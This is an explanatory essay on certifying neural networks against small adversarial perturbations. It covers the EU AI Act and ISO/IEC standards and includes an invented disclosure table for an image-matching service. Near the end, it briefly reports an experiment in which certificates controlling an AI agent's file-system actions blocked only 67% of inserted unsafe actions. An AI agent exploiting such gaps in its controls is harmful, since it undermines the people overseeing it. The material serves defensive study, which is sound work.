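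In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates for changes of limited norm. They agree that real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit and that many can't control every pixel, but they argue that resisting changes within the limit is a minimum requirement. If a face recognition system fails when someone alters each pixel by an invisible amount, an attacker with more freedom can exploit that flaw too.

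They also argue that there is no good alternative to norms for proofs. Nobody can write down exactly which changes preserve an image's meaning. A second neural network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, so the certificate would be unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues start from much the same difficulty but conclude that optimising for a norm can do harm.

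The argument for a minimum requirement holds when the radius is small enough that no change within it would alter a person's answer. It fails for the digits above, where the network must make mistakes to meet the requirement. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit, but their proof assumes that no allowed change alters the true label, an assumption that is false for MNIST at 0.4 per pixel.

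The second main argument for certificates is that proofs end the cycle of attack and defence. An empirical score can fall whenever someone invents a better attack, as happened to some RobustBench entries, but a valid certificate also covers future attacks. Testing cannot provide this advantage, though the cycle continues outside the certified set.

A certificate can also show that an attack of limited size did not change the system's answer. This conflicts with *Position*, which says that a certificate gives no information about whether an input has been attacked. Suppose a system receives a photo and certifies its answer for all changes of up to ε. If an attacker altered the photo by at most ε, the original is within ε of the photo the system received, so the certificate covers the original too and the system would have given it the same answer.

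In the impostor example, the certified radius of 0.39 therefore means that either the impostor's unaltered photo would also have matched or the alteration was larger than 0.39. This is useful to know, although it doesn't show that the match is genuine. *Position* itself accepts that the answer stays the same if the attacker is known to stay within the certified limit. The two papers mainly disagree about how useful that condition is, given that a defender usually can't enforce it.

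The argument also requires a certificate for each input the system receives, not just for test images. Randomized smoothing is usually too slow for this. Mangal and colleagues favour networks with a small Lipschitz constant, which developers can calculate once in advance. They cite a proof that if different classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify in this way. The proof doesn't show that training will find that function, and approximating it may take a much larger network.

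### Which objections concern the mathematics?

Only rounding errors, coding errors and faulty proofs make a certificate false. The other objections concern what it covers or how people describe it.

| Objection | Is the certificate still true? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It can certify a wrong or attacked input | Yes | Calling it a proof of stability, not of correctness |
| It excludes rotations, makeup and other large changes | Yes | Stating the perturbation set, and certifying other sets where possible |
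| It includes changes that alter the meaning | Yes | A smaller or different perturbation set |
| It ignores poisoned training data | Yes | Separate proofs and checks for the training data |
| Rounding or code makes the radius too large | No | Outward rounding and checked code |
| Many inputs have no certificate | None was issued | Tighter proofs, and a safe way to handle refusals |
| Attackers can use the radius | Yes | Restricting access, though nobody has shown how much this helps |

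The objection that perturbations can change an input's meaning is the hardest to classify. The proof is valid, but it proves the wrong property for that task, so better wording can't fix the problem. This is a mathematical objection to the choice of perturbation set, and it becomes more serious as certified radii grow.

The objection about correctness is mostly about how certificates are described. Researchers who report certified accuracy already check the answers against labels, so their results aren't wrong. The danger comes when a company tells customers that a "certified" system is safe from attack. *Position* warns that such claims could become security theatre and lead users to neglect other defences. That is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it happening and doesn't measure how users understand certificates.

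## How should the remaining risk of a deployed system be reported?

A customer who reads that an image-matching service is "certified" needs to know which changes the proof covers, how many inputs have a certificate, and how often the service still fails under attack. The risk that remains after all the defences are in place is called the residual risk. European law will require providers of some AI systems to keep it acceptable and to tell their customers how robust the system is. International standards describe ways to measure robustness, but neither the law nor the standards require a certified radius.

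### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to robustness.

Article 9 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider that puts a system on the market to reduce its risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. It requires testing before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider can't choose the thresholds after seeing the results.

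Article 13, in the Commission's edition, covers what the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The article explicitly requires metrics for accuracy, but its wording doesn't clearly require them for robustness. A provider might argue that "robust to small image changes" is enough, though a deployer would learn almost nothing from that.

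Article 15, also in the Commission's edition, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness throughout the system's life. It names adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. It requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no test or threshold itself. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine the legal challenges and shortcomings of these provisions, which they say earlier work had largely neglected.

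A provider could therefore submit a certified radius as evidence, but these three articles do not require one. Elsewhere, the Act uses "certificate" to mean a document in which an outside assessor confirms that a system meets the legal requirements. A face identification system could hold such a certificate without a mathematical proof of its robustness on any photo.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law entered into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It delays the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public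 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Many embedding systems do not fall under these rules. The biometric uses in Annex III are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. A phone that checks its owner's face, or a service that looks for copies of product photos, would normally be outside the high-risk category.

### NIST and ISO/IEC

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks and defences and discusses the limitations of existing defences. It gives developers and regulators common terms for specifying in a disclosure whether "robust" refers to evasion, poisoning or privacy attacks. NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary, so they don't require anyone to produce a certificate.

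The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series called *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029). Part 1 (2021) is a background report on existing methods. Part 2 (2023) comes closest to requiring certificates, because it explains how to prove robustness with formal methods such as bound propagation, but developers can choose whether to use those methods.

An honest disclosure should separately report the three possible outcomes of a check described in Part 2: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 2 also warns that a proof about one test image doesn't extend to other images. A fair comparison of two networks requires the same task, input domain and objective, so an L2 radius for one encoder can't be fairly compared with an L∞ radius for another.

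ISO/IEC's Part 3 (2025) covers statistical methods. ISO's website still listed it as a draft in June 2026, after voting had closed. It requires developers to set thresholds before they test, and to test perturbations both separately and in meaningful combinations. It describes one family of sampling methods as "not sound", meaning they can find failures but can't guarantee there are none. Randomized smoothing falls between the two parts because it uses sampling but still provides a proof with a stated chance of error. A disclosure that calls such a certificate a "formal proof" should also state its chance of error.

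### A disclosure for an image-matching service

Suppose a service checks uploads against 50,000 licensed photos to find copies. It shrinks each upload to 224 × 224 pixels and makes several versions with added noise. It matches each noisy version to the nearest stored photo, or records "no match" if none is close enough, and counts each result as one vote. The service reports the majority result, and sends the upload to a person if the vote is too close. The figures in this example disclosure are invented.

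| Item | Published information (invented) |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Any change to the shrunken upload with an L2 norm up to the stated radius, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Certification settings | σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies, error allowance α = 0.001 per certificate |
| Genuine copies correctly matched and certified, out of 2,000 | 96% at radius 0, 78% at 0.25, 52% at 0.50, 11% at 0.75, none above 0.80 |
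| Noisy copies used in service | 100 per upload, with no certificate |
| The same 2,000 copies in service, without an attack | 94% correct, 4% abstentions, 2% wrong |
| Attack method | Full access to the network, 200 steps, gradients averaged over 64 noisy copies, aimed at the match decision |
| Genuine copies attacked to avoid a match, norm 0.50 | 500 tested, 31 missed (6.2%), 47 abstentions (9.4%) |
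| Genuine copies attacked to avoid a match, norm 4 | 500 tested, 212 missed (42.4%), 58 abstentions (11.6%) |
| Unrelated images attacked to force a match, norm 0.50 | 500 tested, none matched |
| Unrelated images without an attack | 100,000 tested, 12 matched (0.012%) |
| Gallery | Version 14, with 50,000 photos |
| Not tested | Cropping, rotation, mirror images, added text, tampering with the gallery, poisoned training data |

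The certified share at radius 0 is higher than the share correct in service because certification uses 10,000 noisy copies, which can settle some votes that are too close to decide with the service's 100. Without the row on sample counts, a customer might assume that the service computes the certified result for every upload.

At norm 0.50, the proof covers 52% of genuine copies and the attack makes the service miss about 6%. For the remaining 42% or so, the proof failed and the attack didn't cause a miss, but a better attack might. Abstentions need to be reported separately because an attacker can trigger them even within the certified radius. If the service let uploads through whenever it abstained, those 47 abstentions would be successful attacks too.

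The report also needs to translate the norms into pixel changes for readers who don't work with them. A change of norm 0.50, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by a third of a grey level. A change of norm 4, spread the same way, alters each value by less than three grey levels. Hardly anyone would notice that, yet a change of this norm defeats the service on 42% of copies.

The row for unrelated images would show whether a hash matches everything, as C-PDQ did. Even the good result in this example means about 120 false matches per million unrelated uploads. The rate would probably rise as the gallery grows, because each added photo is another chance of a false match.

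Since the disclosure reveals σ, the service should keep its vote counts private so that attackers can't calculate a radius for each upload.

The disclosure for a face-matching service would need additional rows. Kilany and Mahfouz treat physical attacks, such as 3D masks and replayed videos, separately from small changes to pixel values. The disclosure should also give separate results for impersonation and for avoiding recognition.

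### What zero failures in 500 tests allows

In the example, none of the 500 attacks on unrelated images produced a false match. If the true success rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006.$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

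Providers should compare the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, rather than the measured rate, with the pass threshold. Under the draft of Part 3, a system counts as robust to a given perturbation if its measured failure rate is below a threshold set in advance. With a threshold of 0.5%, a system with zero failures in 500 tests would pass, though 500 tests are too few to show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. Showing that would take 598 tests without a failure, or 2,995 for a threshold of 0.1%.

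A real attacker's chance of success could exceed even the 0.6%, because the 500 tests applied one attack, with one budget, to randomly chosen images. A real attacker can look for a vulnerable image, use a stronger attack or make a larger change. They can also keep trying. If the success rate were 0.6% per image, running the same attack on 500 different images would give a 95% chance of at least one false match.

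### What an error allowance of 0.001 allows

An allowance of α = 0.001 means that each attempt to certify an input has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate because of unlucky sampling. Over a million attempts, the expected number of false certificates is at most

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000.$$

This holds even if the errors are not independent. The actual number could be higher in an unlucky run, but it will often be far lower because the calculation allows for the worst case on every input.

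The limit applies to attempts, not to issued certificates. If a million attempts produced only 50,000 certificates, up to 1,000 of those (2%) could still be expected to be false. A disclosure should therefore also give the number of attempts.

Providers can reduce this error by lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million, which brings the expected number down to at most one. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, this change reduces the largest possible radius only from 0.80 to 0.75.

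A false certificate states a larger radius than the evidence supports, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack. There may be no harmful change within that radius, or attackers might not look for one. An attacker can also defeat a service whose certificates are all true, by making a change larger than the radius or attacking an input that has no certificate.

To estimate the chance of harm, a provider would also need to know how often people attack, which inputs they choose and what methods they use. Laboratory tests can't supply that information, but the provider can state a conditional result. For example, if people submitted 1,000 copies a month altered with the norm-4 attack, and those copies resembled the test images, the service would miss about 424 of them. A deployer can then judge whether 1,000 is realistic and how much harm each miss would cause.

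### Certificates for a declared list of edits

For text, a provider can list the edits that a certificate covers instead of giving a radius. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes certificates based on a finite set of edits declared in advance, such as ten rewordings of a search query. Because the set is finite, a program can embed every version and record the largest distance that any of them moves the embedding. Lean, a tool that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the conclusions drawn from that distance. It doesn't verify the encoder, so the embeddings are unverified inputs to the proof.

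Suppose a query's embedding is at (0.8, 0.6) with a margin of 0.14, and ten rewordings of the query move the embedding by at most 0.10. All ten then get the same result as the original. This guarantee doesn't cover an eleventh rewording, even if it differs from one of the ten by a single letter.

Someone also has to decide that the ten rewordings mean the same thing. Lean can't check this, so Koomullil makes it a named assumption, one of five that depend on the judgement of people or machine-learning models. Anyone who receives the certificate can see these assumptions and reject the certificate if they disagree. This is an advantage over a certificate whose assumptions appear only in a research paper.

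The certificates also include a check that the encoder can tell harmless edits from important ones. It compares how far the embedding moves under edits that preserve the meaning ($R_{\text{inv}}$) and under edits that should change it ($R_{\text{sig}}$), and requires

$$R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2 > 0.$$

A collapsed encoder would fail this check because both distances would be zero. Koomullil tested the condition on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents. It held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries written to be difficult. Search queries are usually short, so the method may work better for stored documents than for queries.

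Koomullil also proposes an "assurance card" to accompany each answer. It gives one of four verdicts (certified, partial, residue or abstain), where "residue" means that the system has dropped the claims it couldn't certify and kept the rest. Other fields include stability, scope and how recent the evidence is. A separate policy sets which cards a deployment accepts, so a hospital could reject an answer that a shopping site would use. The card is only a specification so far, and the paper's two completed examples use illustrative numbers.

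For a system with several stages, the paper combines the certificates into one limit on how much the input may change:

$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the margin at stage i, and $g_j$ is the most that stage j can magnify a disturbance. If an encoder has a gain of 1.6 and the matching stage has a margin of 0.14, the limit is 0.14/1.6, or about 0.09, the same as the radius calculated earlier for the photo. If the matching stage can then double a disturbance before it reaches a third stage with a margin of 0.1, the limit drops to 0.1/3.2, or about 0.03. Each gain has to hold for every input the stage might receive, and testing a list of edits doesn't establish that.

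Another of Koomullil's experiments used similar certificates to control an AI agent's actions on a file system. The proof for a sequence of actions needed no unproved assumptions, but the system blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions that the test inserted, because its rules didn't describe the others. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. A declared list of edits can be incomplete in the same way, so it also needs attack tests.

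### When to certify again

A certificate applies to one exact system. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new legal assessment after a "substantial modification", and Recital 128, an explanatory passage, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Mathematical certificates can lapse after much smaller changes, such as adding one photo to the gallery. Both passages are cited from the European Commission's web edition, which doesn't yet include the 2026 amendments to Article 43.

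| Change | Existing certificates | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder weights, or the same weights rounded to fewer digits | No longer apply | Repeat all proofs and tests |
| New way of cropping or resizing images | No longer apply | Repeat all proofs and tests |
| New match threshold or gallery photos | No longer apply | Recount the votes, then repeat the attack and false-match tests |
| Fewer noisy copies in service | Still true of the ideal vote | Measure errors and abstentions again |
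| Stronger attack published | Still true | Repeat the attack tests |
| Different kinds of uploads | Still true for the old test images | Collect new test images and measure every share again |
| Error found in the proof or code | Possibly false | Withdraw them, correct the error and recompute |

The draft of Part 3 also recommends rechecking robustness when deployment on new hardware changes a network's arithmetic. Developers often round weights to fewer digits to make an encoder run faster, and the rounded network is a different function from the one they certified.

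Changes outside the encoder can affect results just as much. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which aligning each detected face before embedding it raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of its errors. An update to the alignment software could change a face-matching service's results even if the encoder stayed the same.

New gallery photos are the most frequent change, and the owner can handle them without running the encoder on all the noisy copies again by storing the embeddings from certification. For 2,000 test images, 10,000 noisy copies of each and 768 numbers per embedding, this takes about 61 gigabytes. When a new photo arrives, a program checks which noisy copies are now closer to it than to any other gallery photo and recounts their votes. The stated error allowance still holds for the new gallery, provided nobody used the stored noise to choose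 the photo.

Attack tests take longer, so a service that adds photos every day can't repeat them after every addition. Part 3 would have developers decide, based on the risk, how often to reassess, using data that represents current use. The image-matching service could, for example, repeat its attack tests every three months and whenever the gallery has grown by 5%, and publish the gallery version beside each result.
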